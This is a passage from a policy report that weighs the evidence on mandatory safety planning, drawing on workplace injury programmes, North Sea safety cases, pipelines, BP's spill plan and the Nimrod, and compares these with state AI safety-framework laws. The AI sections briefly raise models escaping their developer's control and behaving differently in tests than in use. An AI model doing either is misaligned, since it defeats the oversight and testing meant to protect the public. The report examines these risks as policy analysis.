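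Len Welsh, who ran Cal/OSHA from 2003 to 2011, told Insurance Journal that the study couldn't show whether inspectors had done too little, because that would require reading each inspection file. The agency had roughly 240 inspectors for 1.3 million businesses, and he argued that half a day spent on one or two tickets might be better spent pursuing employers in the underground economy. He read the results as an endorsement of the programme, which he said would benefit employers who carried it out but not those who left it unused.

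Welsh's reading of the results is reasonable and his point about resources is strong, but his defence of the inspections is less persuasive. According to the draft, the man who had directed Cal/OSHA for most of the previous decade, a description that fits Welsh, had told the researchers that inspectors relied too heavily on checking that the document existed. The practical disagreement is about how to use a limited number of inspectors. Mendeloff and colleagues suggested that inspectors who found a hazard, such as an unguarded machine, should ask how the employer's programme had allowed it, so that they also tested the plan. They accepted that inspections would take longer and that there would therefore be fewer of them.

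A voluntary scheme in Pennsylvania had similar results. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, concluded that the programme probably prevented injuries where firms carried it out, but that too few participating firms complied for it to have an overall effect.

### Did injuries fall across whole states?

If a mandate works by persuading employers whom inspectors never visit, its effect should appear in statewide figures. RAND looked for this effect in workplace deaths, which employers find harder to hide than injuries. California's death rate did not improve relative to other states after 1991, and for several years it fell more slowly than in the rest of the country. In construction, the deadliest sector, California's record was about average among the large states. A recession and many other changes in these years could have hidden a modest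 benefit, but probably not a large one.

Studies of statewide injury rates have been more favourable to mandates. In 1998 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) calculated that injury rates had fallen by an average of 18 per cent in states that introduced mandates. Smitha and colleagues (2001) compared states with and without mandates and estimated that they reduced injuries by 4 to 13 per cent, depending on the statistical model.

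LaTourrette and Mendeloff reviewed this work in 2008 and did not think it established that mandates were effective. OSHA had not accounted for other influences on injury rates. In California, for instance, the legislature cut workers' compensation benefits sharply in 1993, which gave injured workers less reason to report their injuries. Smitha and colleagues tried to account for such influences, but their result depended heavily on a few states. The studies also disagreed about which states had a mandate, partly because several states had a mandate in law but showed no sign of enforcing it.

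States with safer workplaces can even report more injuries. Mendeloff later found that in construction the states with the lowest death rates reported the highest rates of non-fatal injury, and vice versa, most likely because some states record injuries more fully than others. At a Senate hearing in 1998, a Republican chairman asked why Washington, Hawaii and California had some of the country's highest injury rates if their mandatory programmes worked. All three also had some of the country's lowest death rates, but nobody mentioned this. Uneven recording could make a mandate look good or bad, depending on which states had the mandate.

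*The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014) was an attempt to address several of these objections. Its data covered plumbers, electricians, painters and roofers in 41 states from 1982 to 2008. The model compared each trade in each state with itself over time, so permanent differences between states, such as climate, could not affect the result. It also controlled for wages, unemployment, union membership and insurance costs. In states where few construction workers belonged to a union, mandates were associated with 32 per cent fewer injuries overall and 38 per cent fewer injuries that led to lost workdays.

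The estimated effect shrank as union membership rose. According to the study, this was because unions and contractors already ran joint training schemes, so a mandate added less. This fits the idea that planning requirements help most where good practice is missing. It is discouraging for the AI laws, because most of their main targets had published frameworks before any state required one.

There are good reasons to doubt that the true effect was as large as 32 per cent. OSHA, which favoured a national mandate, expected injuries to fall by 15 to 35 per cent at an employer that adopted a programme, but by only about 12 per cent across all employers, since many already had one. The 12 per cent figure is the closer comparison, because the construction estimate is an average over every contractor in a trade, including those that ignored the law. The model also assumed that injury rates would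 otherwise have followed a straight-line trend (on a logarithmic scale). Mandates tend to appear in the later years of the data, so if injuries nationwide fell faster in those years for some other reason, the estimate would wrongly include that extra decline.

The construction study also had no information about enforcement, and it excluded deaths. It found that mandates reduced serious injuries more than minor ones. Safer work might explain this, but employers could produce much the same pattern by recording serious injuries as minor. The study's statistical model included indirect measures of how honestly employers report, but it is unclear whether those measures were good enough.

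### Illness is harder to attribute to planning

California's workplace programme is meant to prevent illness as well as injury. RAND could count acute conditions such as dermatitis when employers reported them, but it could not track chronic diseases caused by noise or toxic chemicals. These may take decades to appear, and by then a worker may have had several employers.

HACCP is the planning system for American meat, seafood and juice. The juice and meat rules also set required results. Juice processors must reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000, and the meat rule came with limits on salmonella. If fewer people fell ill after either rule, the required results, rather than the plans, might be the reason. Researchers could separate the two effects only by finding producers that had to plan without having to meet a required result, or the reverse.

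If a food rule succeeded, that would therefore be stronger evidence for requiring both plans and results than for requiring plans alone, as the American state AI laws do.

### The results together

| Rule | Comparison | Result | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics planning in 14 states (Bennear) | Plants in other states | Larger fall in pounds released; more source reduction | Plants reported their own releases; states chose whether to legislate |
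| California programme, after citations for specific duties (Mendeloff and colleagues, draft) | Other inspected workplaces | About 20% fewer injuries (95% range: 37% fewer to 2% more) | No effect in a second data set; regression to the mean |
| California programme, after citations for the document only (same draft) | Other inspected workplaces | No clear change (95% range: 10% fewer to 50% more) | Better recording of injuries could hide a benefit |
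| California programme, all employers (same draft) | Other states | No relative improvement in deaths | Many other influences on death rates |
| Mandates in several states (OSHA) | States without mandates | 18% fewer injuries | No allowance for other influences |
| Mandates in several states (Smitha and colleagues) | States without mandates | 4 to 13% fewer injuries | Reliance on a few states; uneven reporting |
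| Mandates in construction (2014 construction study) | The same trades over time, in 41 states | 32% fewer injuries where unions were weak | No data on enforcement or deaths; assumed trend |

The 95 per cent ranges follow from the estimates and *p*-values in RAND's draft.

The most credible gains came among chemical users in the planning states and among California employers that had to correct specific failures. In both cases, people already knew of measures that would help, such as replacing a solvent, mending a leaking process or training staff to use a machine. Managers were already counting pounds of chemicals released or workers hurt, so they could tell within a year or so whether the measures were working. The laws also reached organisations that still had easy improvements to make.

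This list leaves out strict inspection, which seems to have been decisive in California, because many Massachusetts manufacturers carried out their toxics plans even though no law required them to. AI developers also get quick feedback on some precautions, such as the safeguards that users try to get past, but not on precautions against catastrophes.

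## Did mandatory plans prevent disasters?

Oil-rig explosions, pipeline ruptures and hurricanes resemble AI catastrophes more closely than routine workplace injuries do, because they are rare and a single one can outweigh years of good results. Few industries have enough disasters to compare the rate before and after a law, so researchers count smaller failures, add up losses or investigate one accident in detail.

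### Local plans and natural disasters

When the planning scholar Raymond Burby studied disaster losses in the United States, 24 states required local governments to write comprehensive plans, which guide where and how people build. Ten states required those plans to deal with natural hazards, which a town might do by keeping new houses off a floodplain.

Burby examined insured losses to homes from 226 disasters between 1994 and 2000, excluding earthquakes. Insurance Journal reported in 2002 that losses averaged $64 per person in states that required hazard planning, 30 per cent less than the $92 in states that didn't. In metropolitan areas, losses averaged $86 with the requirement and $155 without it.

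Those averages don't account for how often storms strike each state or what its houses are worth. Burby's adjusted estimates are much smaller. He calculated that if every state had required comprehensive plans, insured losses would have been 0.52 per cent lower, and that requiring the plans to consider hazards would have saved another 0.47 per cent. Together, the savings come to about $213 million, with a 95 per cent range of $115 million to $311 million.

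The 1 per cent saving is a share of all losses, including those in states that already had a mandate, so it can't be compared directly with the 30 per cent gap. But three-quarters of American counties were in states without a hazard-planning mandate. If the mandate cut losses by 30 per cent, extending it to those counties would probably have saved far more than 1 per cent, so most of the raw gap must have had other causes. The adjusted figure could still understate the long-run effect, because a land-use plan mainly affects new buildings and a town replaces few of its houses in seven years. If the states that required plans also had stricter building codes that the analysis missed, the figure could instead be too high.

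A mandate doesn't guarantee a good plan. The Association of American Universities (AAU) describes research on hazard-planning mandates suggesting that plans tend to be just above the minimum a local government needs to stay eligible for federal money. AAU also cites evidence that better plans are associated with lower losses.

*Plan quality and mitigating damage from natural disasters*, by Nelson and French, examines whether better plans reduced damage from the January 1994 earthquake in Northridge, Los Angeles. California had required land-use plans for nearly thirty years, and had made local governments include earthquake hazards in them since an earthquake in 1971, according to the project's entry on Grantome, a database of research grants. Because the mandate covered every community, the researchers could only compare communities with better and worse plans. French found that location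 and local geology were the best predictors of damage, but that better plans were associated with a small, statistically significant reduction. A city that writes a careful plan may also inspect its buildings carefully, and later research found that enforcing building codes mattered too. The Northridge evidence therefore supports good planning, but it can't show that the mandate made anyone plan well.

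### Safety cases in the North Sea

In July 1988 flammable vapour leaked from a faulty pump flange on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and exploded. The disaster killed 167 of the 229 people on board. Until then the Department of Energy had regulated offshore safety through detailed rules, and companies had little incentive to look for dangers particular to their platforms. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, and in 1992 the government began requiring safety cases.

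A safety case is a document in which an operator identifies the major accidents that could happen on its installation and shows that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator must do this before it can run an installation in British waters. This duty is stronger than the one in the American AI laws, because those laws don't require a developer to get its framework approved.

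Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, used past oil and gas leaks to test whether safety had improved. A leak of this kind started the Piper Alpha disaster, and there were 4,294 between 1992 and 2012. The researchers modelled the number of leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for how many installations were operating and their age, type, location and water depth. Leaks fell by about 3.2 per cent a year, or roughly 40 per cent over the whole period.

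Safety cases may have caused little of the decline. They applied to every British installation, so there was no comparison group. Instead, the researchers treated any downward trend that remained after their adjustments as evidence for the new regime. When the researchers added the oil price to the model, the estimated decline shrank to 0.8 per cent a year, which they could not distinguish from no decline. Oil prices rose for much of the same period, so their effect is hard to separate from that of time.

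The timing also makes it hard to credit safety cases with the drop in leaks. When the model estimates each year separately, leaks stay close to their 1995 level until 2004, then fall to about 60 per cent of that level by 2008 and stay there for two more years. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which probably reflects a problem with the data.) Safety cases might have taken more than a decade to work, but other changes came closer to the drop. In *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had taken over from the Department of Energy as regulator, described a joint campaign with industry to reduce leaks and said its inspectors were targeting the worst installations. HSE also set targets for cutting the more serious leaks (HSE, *RR672*).

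On the other hand, the study could have missed an early benefit. The leak database resulted from the Cullen inquiry, according to HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system*, so it has no figures from before the disaster. Some progress could also have been hidden by better reporting, which the regulator suspected was behind a surge in recorded minor leaks around 2000.

Fewer leaks did not always mean less danger. Major leaks fell steeply between the late 1990s and 2011/12, according to figures from Acheampong and colleagues. In 2012 the Elgin platform leaked for more than 50 days. In 2013 the regulator announced that total leaks were at their lowest since 1996 but major leaks had risen, as Energy Voice reported in *HSE admits more to be done as number of serious leaks rises*. Five years later the regulator warned operators that they had come "perilously close to disaster", according to JPT's *Offshore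 Industry Has Come 'Perilously Close to Disaster'*.

### Gas pipelines

The results from American gas pipelines are less encouraging but more informative. Since 2004, companies that run large transmission pipelines have had to write and carry out an "integrity management" programme for every stretch in a populated area. They must identify the threats to each stretch, rank the risks, test the pipe, repair the defects they find and test again within seven years. The rule combines planning with fixed duties, including a requirement to test every covered stretch for the first time by December 2012.

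The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, evaluated the rule after ten years. Its report, *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), found no evidence that incidents in the populated areas had declined. Significant incidents are those that killed someone, put someone in hospital or cost more than $50,000 in 1984 dollars. Across all transmission pipelines, they rose from an average of 0.13 per 1,000 miles a year in the decade before the rule to 0.19 in the decade after. The rate had been climbing before 2004 and then levelled off.

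None of this proves that the rule failed. Price changes may have pushed more incidents over the cost threshold. The covered stretches made up only about 7 per cent of the network, so a large improvement on them could have had little effect on the national rate. Regulators only began recording the length of those stretches in 2010, so nobody can calculate the failure rate on them before the rule.

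The causes of the incidents tell more. The board's figures for 2010 to 2013 make it possible to separate the defects that the required tests are mainly designed to find from everything else:

| Cause of incident, 2010–2013 | Populated areas under the rule | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, or failure of pipe or weld | 5 incidents (0.06 per 1,000 miles a year) | 95 incidents (0.09) |
| All other causes | 37 incidents (0.46) | 238 incidents (0.21) |

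The rates in the table are calculated from the board's counts and mileages. Corrosion and bad welds caused somewhat fewer incidents per mile where the rule applied, although with only five incidents the difference could easily be chance. Incidents from other causes, such as broken equipment and careless digging, were more than twice as common per mile there. Some of that excess is expected, because an accident near houses is more likely to do enough damage to be counted. The pattern still fits the board's conclusion that the rule had kept failures from corrosion and defective pipe low. Companies were supposed to plan for the other threats too, but they had no similar test for them.

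A plan can also lead a company to use the wrong test. In September 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, and the fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E's integrity programme covered the pipe, which was installed in 1956 with a badly welded seam. But PG&E based its analysis on incomplete and inaccurate records, ignored seam cracks it knew about, and chose an inspection method that could not detect seam defects. Its internal reviews were superficial. The California Public Utilities Commission, which was responsible for checking the programme, noticed none of these problems.

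In an earlier accident in Palm City, Florida, the plan did not cover the pipe that burst because the operator had failed to notice that a nearby high school made that stretch of pipe subject to the rule.

### Chemical plants

About 12,000 American facilities that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals have to write risk management plans under a rule from 1996. They must analyse a worst-case release, review their past accidents, prepare for emergencies and, unless the danger to the public is very low, run a full prevention programme. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the rule, reports 147 accidents at 12,396 facilities in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 in 2023. The accident rate fell from 11.9 to 7.0 per 1,000 facilities, or by about 41 per cent.

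The EPA takes the decline as a sign that many facilities already had successful prevention programmes. Under the previous administration, it had tightened the same rule, saying that serious accidents were still happening (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2024). Jeff Ruch of the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility told Inside Climate News that officials had drawn opposite conclusions from the same data, and that the agency had no evidence that plans caused the decline (*Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*).

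Ruch is right about the cause. The figures start 18 years after the agency issued the rule and include no similar plants without plans, so newer equipment or the closure of dangerous plants could explain the fall equally well. His group's figures are also inconclusive. It counted 83 accidents reported to the Chemical Safety Board, a separate federal agency, in 2021 and 131 in 2025. The two agencies record different sets of accidents, and their figures overlap for only three years, so both the fall and the rise could be real.

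The number of accidents also doesn't measure their severity. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), a critique of the proposal, cites 335 accidents between 2014 and 2023 that affected people, property or the environment beyond the plant, about 27 per cent of the total.

The agency has compared states, but only to test one additional requirement, that plants consider safer technologies such as a less hazardous chemical. New Jersey requires this of some plants. In 2019 the agency concluded that accident rates were no lower in places with rules of this kind than in the country as a whole. In 2022 it decided the comparison meant little, because the relevant industries in New Jersey had between zero and two accidents a year.

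### BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico

Some plans failed so badly that the failure is clear without statistics. In June 2009, BP filed a plan of nearly 600 pages for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency in charge of offshore drilling, approved it. The agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2006) required companies to show that they had planned for a spill and were prepared to respond. In April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven crew members died, and engineers took five months to permanently seal the well.

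Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) notes that BP's scenarios included a blowout of up to 250,000 barrels a day, more than the estimated flow from Macondo at the time, and that the company suggested it could cope. But for sites more than ten miles offshore, BP gave a "worst-case" total of only 177,400 barrels, according to Environmental Defense Fund (2010). By early June, the government estimated that 548,000 to 1.12 million barrels had already escaped.

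Nobody seems to have read BP's plan closely. It listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the sensitive wildlife, although none of these animals live in the Gulf. It also named a professor who had died in 2005 as a wildlife expert and gave wrong telephone numbers for several other specialists (The Christian Science Monitor, *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*). Mother Jones' *BP's Gulf Plan* (2010) took the errors as evidence that the officials who approved the plan had not scrutinised it.

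A correct list of animals would not have stopped the oil, because BP had no workable method for closing a blown-out well in deep water and had to devise one during the spill. Staff of the national commission that investigated the disaster praised the response as inventive. They also proposed that oil companies prepare detailed plans for stopping deep-water blowouts, and that the government review those plans and hire more petroleum engineers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill* (2010).

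A response plan could not have prevented the blowout, but BP relied on its promised response when it sought to drill. In a separate 52-page plan for the Macondo well, the company called an accidental spill "unlikely". It expected no significant harm from one because the well was 48 miles from shore and because of "the response capabilities that would be implemented", as quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Document*. BP's response plan was therefore a fantasy document that helped to justify the drilling that led to the disaster, as well as reassuring people.

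### The safety case for the Nimrod

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

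The team had identified the fatal hazard, a hot-air duct that could ignite fuel, and numbered it H73, but nobody had assessed it properly. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work and that they could sign it off, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

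Haddon-Cave thought the people involved never expected to find problems. Nimrods had flown for 30 years, so they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork (quoted in Bruxelles2, 2009). Budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry had also weakened the people who should have checked the work. Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors of safety cases tend to examine how a company produced the document, not whether its conclusions are right. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists this among a dozen common faults.

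He wanted the armed forces to keep writing such documents but to make them shorter, easier to understand and "home-grown", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, which also notes that military safety cases were then only a few years old. Other dangerous industries had gone through similar difficulties.

### How does AI compare?

Planning seems to have worked best against failures that people understood. Pipeline engineers know how corrosion weakens steel and have tools that can find it before the pipe bursts. AI developers understand some dangers almost as well. The theft of model weights, for instance, is largely a computer security problem, and a company can list the accounts, machines and people that a thief would have to get past. Nobody has as dependable a list of the ways a model might escape its developer's control. The promises a developer makes about that danger in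 its framework are more like BP's promises about a deep-water blowout, because the developer may have to invent the remedy during the emergency.

AI developers have one advantage over oil companies because they can put a model through thousands of simulated attacks without hurting anyone, while BP could not deliberately blow out a well as a test. How much this helps depends on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

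The older industries also had accidents to learn from. Chemical plants must review their own accidents when they write a plan, and the North Sea regulator can study thousands of leaks. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the size that California's law describes, so developers have to work from test results and smaller incidents. These could serve the same purpose as the leaks, but the state laws require developers to report few of them. A simple count can also mislead, since the total number of North Sea leaks fell while the worst leaks increased. People mistook the Nimrod's good record over 30 years of service for proof that it was safe, and AI developers may be tempted to make the same mistake, even though their record is much shorter.

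Regulators were often the weakest part of these systems, even in industries that governments had supervised for decades. There were 475 state and federal pipeline safety inspectors in 2014, yet the board found that many operators and inspectors lacked the expertise the programmes required. AI regulators have to judge a newer technology with less agreement about good practice. The EU's AI Office can at least question a signatory's framework, but under the American state laws a developer could meet the duty to publish with a plan as poor as BP's, without any official judging it.

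Officials could have found some of the worst faults without expert knowledge. They could have telephoned the specialists listed in BP's plan, or counted the hazards that BAE Systems had left open. An official who knew little about AI could also check that every threshold in a framework has a test, and that the developer has built the safeguards it lists. But to find the fault at San Bruno, an inspector had to know that PG&E's chosen method could not detect a bad seam. To catch the equivalent mistake at an AI developer, an official would need to know which dangerous abilities a test is likely to miss.

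## Does formal planning help unstable organisations as much as stable ones?

Most of the companies that wrote plans for pipelines, oil platforms and chemical plants were long established and used equipment that lasted for decades. AI developers change much faster. For more than half a century, management researchers have studied whether formal planning helps organisations, and some have asked whether it helps less when conditions are unstable.

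Their studies measure profit, growth or success in reaching goals, not safety. A plan that helps a company grow could even make it more dangerous, for instance by getting a risky product to market sooner. The plans also differ from frontier AI frameworks, because they typically cover what to sell, where to invest and how to compete, and most of the businesses studied chose to write them. The research can therefore help to show whether an unstable organisation can use a written plan, but not whether a framework makes anyone safer.

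### How closely does planning go with success?

Results differ between studies of planning, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses. These usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no straight-line relationship between two things.

*Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (Boyd, 1991) combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. Boyd thought the true relationship was stronger, because questionnaires that measure planning badly make any real connection with performance look weaker. However, *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance: More Evidence* (Capon, Farley and Hulbert, 1994) summarised the overall effect in Boyd's review as "at best extremely weak".

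*Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance* (Miller and Cardinal, 1994) pooled 26 studies and concluded that planning improves performance. But *Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013) reports that the correlations Miller and Cardinal collected ranged from −0.31 to 0.75 for revenue growth and from −0.21 to 0.71 for profitability. Miller and Cardinal attributed most of this variation to differences in the studies' methods.

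A later meta-analysis, *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019), gives a more precise average. It combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.229, with a 95 per cent range of 0.186 to 0.271. Squaring the average shows that differences in planning correspond to about 5 per cent of the variation in performance. With a correlation of this size, about 57 per cent of the half of organisations that planned more would be in the better-performing half, compared with 43 per cent of those that planned less.

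Even 5 per cent may be too high. Most of the studies measured both planning and performance from a single source, usually a survey. A manager who is proud of her company may rate both highly, which creates a correlation even if planning has no effect. Studies that used more than one source found correlations about 0.16 lower, other things being equal. The coefficients that George and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.11 between formal planning and financial performance in American companies when researchers used several sources. That would account for just over 1 per cent of the variation, although the estimate is imprecise. Journals may also have been more willing to publish favourable results. Of two statistical tests for this problem, one found clear signs of it and the other didn't.

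The correlation between planning and performance also varies widely around the average from one setting to another. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, the spread in these data implies that planning goes with worse performance in about one setting in ten. It is worth checking whether those settings include unstable organisations.

In *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2022) had the most data to answer this question. They analysed 183 samples, 84 of them for the first time, and corrected for measurement error. They too found that planning is associated with better performance, and the relationship was stable over time and across types of planning.

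| Meta-analysis | Data | Average relationship | Influence of circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | 29 samples, 2,496 organisations | Modest, probably underestimated | Criticised how earlier studies had handled them, especially differences between industries |
| Miller and Cardinal | 26 studies | Positive | No large effect of firm size, capital intensity or turbulence |
| George and colleagues | 87 correlations from 31 studies | 0.229 | No significant difference by sector or country; size and uncertainty not tested |
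| Hamann and colleagues | 183 samples | Positive | Larger benefits for large firms, manufacturers and firms facing high uncertainty |

George and colleagues argue that critics lack good evidence that planning works only in simple, routine organisations. But their own study didn't compare simple organisations with complex ones, or stable environments with unstable ones, so it can't show whether the critics are right. They recommend that future studies make these comparisons.

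### Why do studies of unstable industries disagree?

In 1984 James Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell published a study of companies in the forest-products industry, which they considered unstable. They described a business problem to executives and asked how their companies would deal with it, including how widely they would search for causes and how carefully they would compare solutions. The companies that made decisions more thoroughly had worse financial results. Fredrickson found the opposite in a companion study of paint manufacturers, whose industry was stable.

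Thoroughness could plausibly hurt a firm in an unstable industry, because conditions may change before it decides. Suppose a sawmill spends three months comparing suppliers of logs. If timber prices change every few weeks, the comparison will be out of date by the time the managers choose, and a less careful rival may already have signed the best contract. A paint manufacturer in a stable market can take three months over a similar decision and lose very little.

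Hamann and colleagues, by contrast, report that planning helps more when environmental uncertainty is high. Their university's announcement, *Does corporate planning pay off?* (TU Dresden, 2023), presents this as a clear answer to managers who doubt that planning is worth it in turbulent times. Miller and Cardinal's result lies between the two, since turbulence made no large difference in the studies they pooled.

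The findings may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Fredrickson and Mitchell measured how thoroughly companies make decisions, while Hamann and colleagues pooled studies of corporate planning. A company can write a plan every year and still make quick decisions, perhaps because the plan has already ruled out most of the options. Ismail and Zhao (2017), in *Comprehensiveness in Strategic Decision Making*, argue that thorough decisions need not be slow. They also distinguish thorough procedures from thorough thinking, and suggest the two could have different effects in fast-changing conditions. In the sawmill, filling in a ten-page form for each supplier would be a thorough procedure, while asking what would happen if prices fell by a third would be thorough thinking.

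This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has shown it is right. George and colleagues found that comprehensive planning, which considers many alternatives before choosing one, had almost as strong a relationship with performance as formal planning did. If comprehensive planning were usually harmful, its average correlation with performance should have been much lower. But it could still be harmful in unstable industries and helpful elsewhere, as Fredrickson and Mitchell's work suggests.

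There are reasons to be cautious about both results. The contrast between forest products and paint comes from only two industries, which differ in more than their stability. Lumber is a commodity, so a mill has little control over its prices, and careful analysis may help a mill less than it helps a company selling branded paint. Hamann and colleagues drew on far more organisations, but they warn that their effects depend on how the original studies measured planning and performance. The larger benefit under environmental uncertainty also appears only in their paper's summary for managers. In the academic summary, the two circumstances for which they found evidence of an influence are task interdependence (how much people rely on each other's work) and uncertainty avoidance (how uncomfortable a country's culture is with ambiguity).

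### Does success come before the plan?

Planning and profit could also be correlated because successful companies start to plan. *Longitudinal Analysis of Relationships Between Planning and Performance in Small Firms* (Gibson and Cassar, 2005) tested this with a government survey that followed 2,956 Australian businesses from 1995 to 1998. Each had fewer than 200 full-time employees at the start. Every year the businesses reported whether they had a documented strategic or business plan.

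Businesses with a plan in all four years generally grew faster than businesses that never had one, which fits the usual view of planning. Gibson and Cassar then compared businesses' growth before and after they introduced a plan with the growth of businesses that hadn't introduced one. They measured growth in staff and sales, and applied four statistical methods to each.

Only one of 32 tests for faster growth after a plan was introduced gave a significant result, and chance alone would produce one or two. There was more evidence of faster growth beforehand. Businesses that introduced plans in 1996 and 1997 had already been taking on staff faster than others, though those that did so in 1998 had not. A growing business may need a plan to manage its extra staff, or a bank may ask to see one before lending it money to expand.

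These results give good reason to doubt that the whole average correlation of 0.229 is an effect of planning, but they don't prove that planning is useless. Gibson and Cassar could follow each business for only a year or two after it introduced a plan, and a new strategy may take longer to have an effect. The survey also recorded only that a plan existed, so a detailed plan counted the same as a few pages written for a bank.

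More recent evidence on planning is also mixed. *Small Business Planning is Sticky* (2025) followed small firms over time and used several methods to estimate the effect of planning on turnover per employee. It concluded that firms tend to keep their planning habits, but that planning doesn't guarantee success.

Reverse causation might also help explain the disagreement about unstable industries. In a volatile market, perhaps only prosperous companies can afford planning staff, so planning would be correlated with success even if it contributed nothing. Companies might also analyse their decisions more carefully because they are struggling, which would produce Fredrickson and Mitchell's result. *Inertia and Creeping Rationality in Strategic Decision Processes* (Fredrickson and Iaquinto, 1989), a follow-up study, makes this second possibility somewhat less likely. It gave the same questionnaires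 to 45 firms in the two industries in 1986 and found that their thoroughness had changed only modestly. If companies became more thorough whenever their results were poor, their thoroughness should have changed more. A long-standing weakness, such as an indecisive management team, could still have caused both the lengthy analysis and the poor results.

### Do companies use their plans, and do they revise them?

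Studies of strategic planning have typically compared companies' ability to draw up plans with their profits, without measuring whether anyone carried the plans out. Amoo, Lodorfos and Mahtab (2022), in *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research*, argue that this is a main reason for the studies' inconsistent results.

Capon, Farley and Hulbert's research shows how much the definition of planning can matter. Their interviewers visited 113 large American manufacturers and asked whether each regularly developed a formal corporate plan. Seventy said yes and 43 said no, and the two groups' returns on capital did not differ significantly. The researchers then classified the companies by what their planning contained. Sixty-one had plans that dealt with long-term choices about where to put resources. Most of the others had plans that were little more than budgets and projections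 of existing trends.

The content of the plans mattered more than whether companies had them. Companies with the most developed strategic planning earned an average of 12.0 per cent on their capital, while companies whose divisions wrote mainly financial plans earned 9.2 per cent. By 1991, about 69 per cent of the strategic planners still existed as independent companies, compared with about 41 per cent of the rest. Planning may not have caused these differences, since well-run companies may also write better plans. Seven companies that did no long-term planning had the highest average return, 13.2 per cent, but one very successful company accounted for much of that, and only two of the seven were still independent in 1991.

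This resembles the evidence on California's workplace safety programmes, where writing the missing document did little by itself. But the manufacturers weren't trying to prevent injuries, so their results don't confirm the safety finding.

Frequent revision could explain why planning might work in unstable conditions even though lengthy analysis doesn't. A sawmill could set a maximum price for logs in advance and adjust it every month, which would give it the discipline of a plan without a three-month wait for each decision. Kerr, Way and Thacker, in *An analysis of resource development and performance in the small firm*, found that flexible, short-term planning improved the performance of small firms. Wolf and Floyd describe similar practices in larger companies, including shorter planning periods and targets for operations and the environment as well as profit. They also point out that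 flexibility can require more formal procedures in some respects, such as a regular way to connect the company's overall direction to particular actions.

This explanation is reasonable but not yet established. None of the meta-analyses shows that companies in uncertain industries do better if they revise their plans more often. George and colleagues name plan flexibility as a subject for further research.

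The studies probably conflict mainly because they measured different things. Fredrickson and Mitchell didn't study whether companies had plans. Their findings are evidence against long deliberation in one unstable industry, but much weaker evidence against writing down goals and rules in advance. The larger benefit that Hamann and colleagues report is too uncertain to show that instability makes planning more useful.

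### New companies and large companies

A company can also be unstable internally, even if its market is stable. New companies, for example, are still working out what to sell and who should do what.

Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010), in *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, pooled studies of small firms and found that planning helped on average, but helped new firms less than established ones. A new firm has little experience to plan from. A bakery that has been open for ten years can forecast its December sales from earlier Decembers, while a new one has to guess. Brinckmann and colleagues recommend that founders combine planning with learning as they go.

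Two studies of Swedish start-ups reached different conclusions about the value of early planning. In 2003 Frédéric Delmar and Scott Shane reported that, among 223 new ventures, those whose founders planned were less likely to close and developed their products faster. A year later Benson Honig and Tomas Karlsson found that, among 396 people trying to start a business, those who wrote a business plan did not become more profitable over the next two years. Many seemed to have written one because a funder or adviser expected it, or because other founders in their industry had written one.

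The studies disagree less than they appear to, because closing down and making a profit are different outcomes. Planning could help a founder keep going without helping her make money, and might sometimes keep a bad idea alive for longer. Determined founders may also be more likely both to plan and to persist, and this selection effect is hard to remove without randomly assigning people to write plans. Honig and Karlsson's finding about motives is more relevant to a legal mandate. If founders write plans mainly to satisfy someone else, there is less reason to expect the plans to change what they do.

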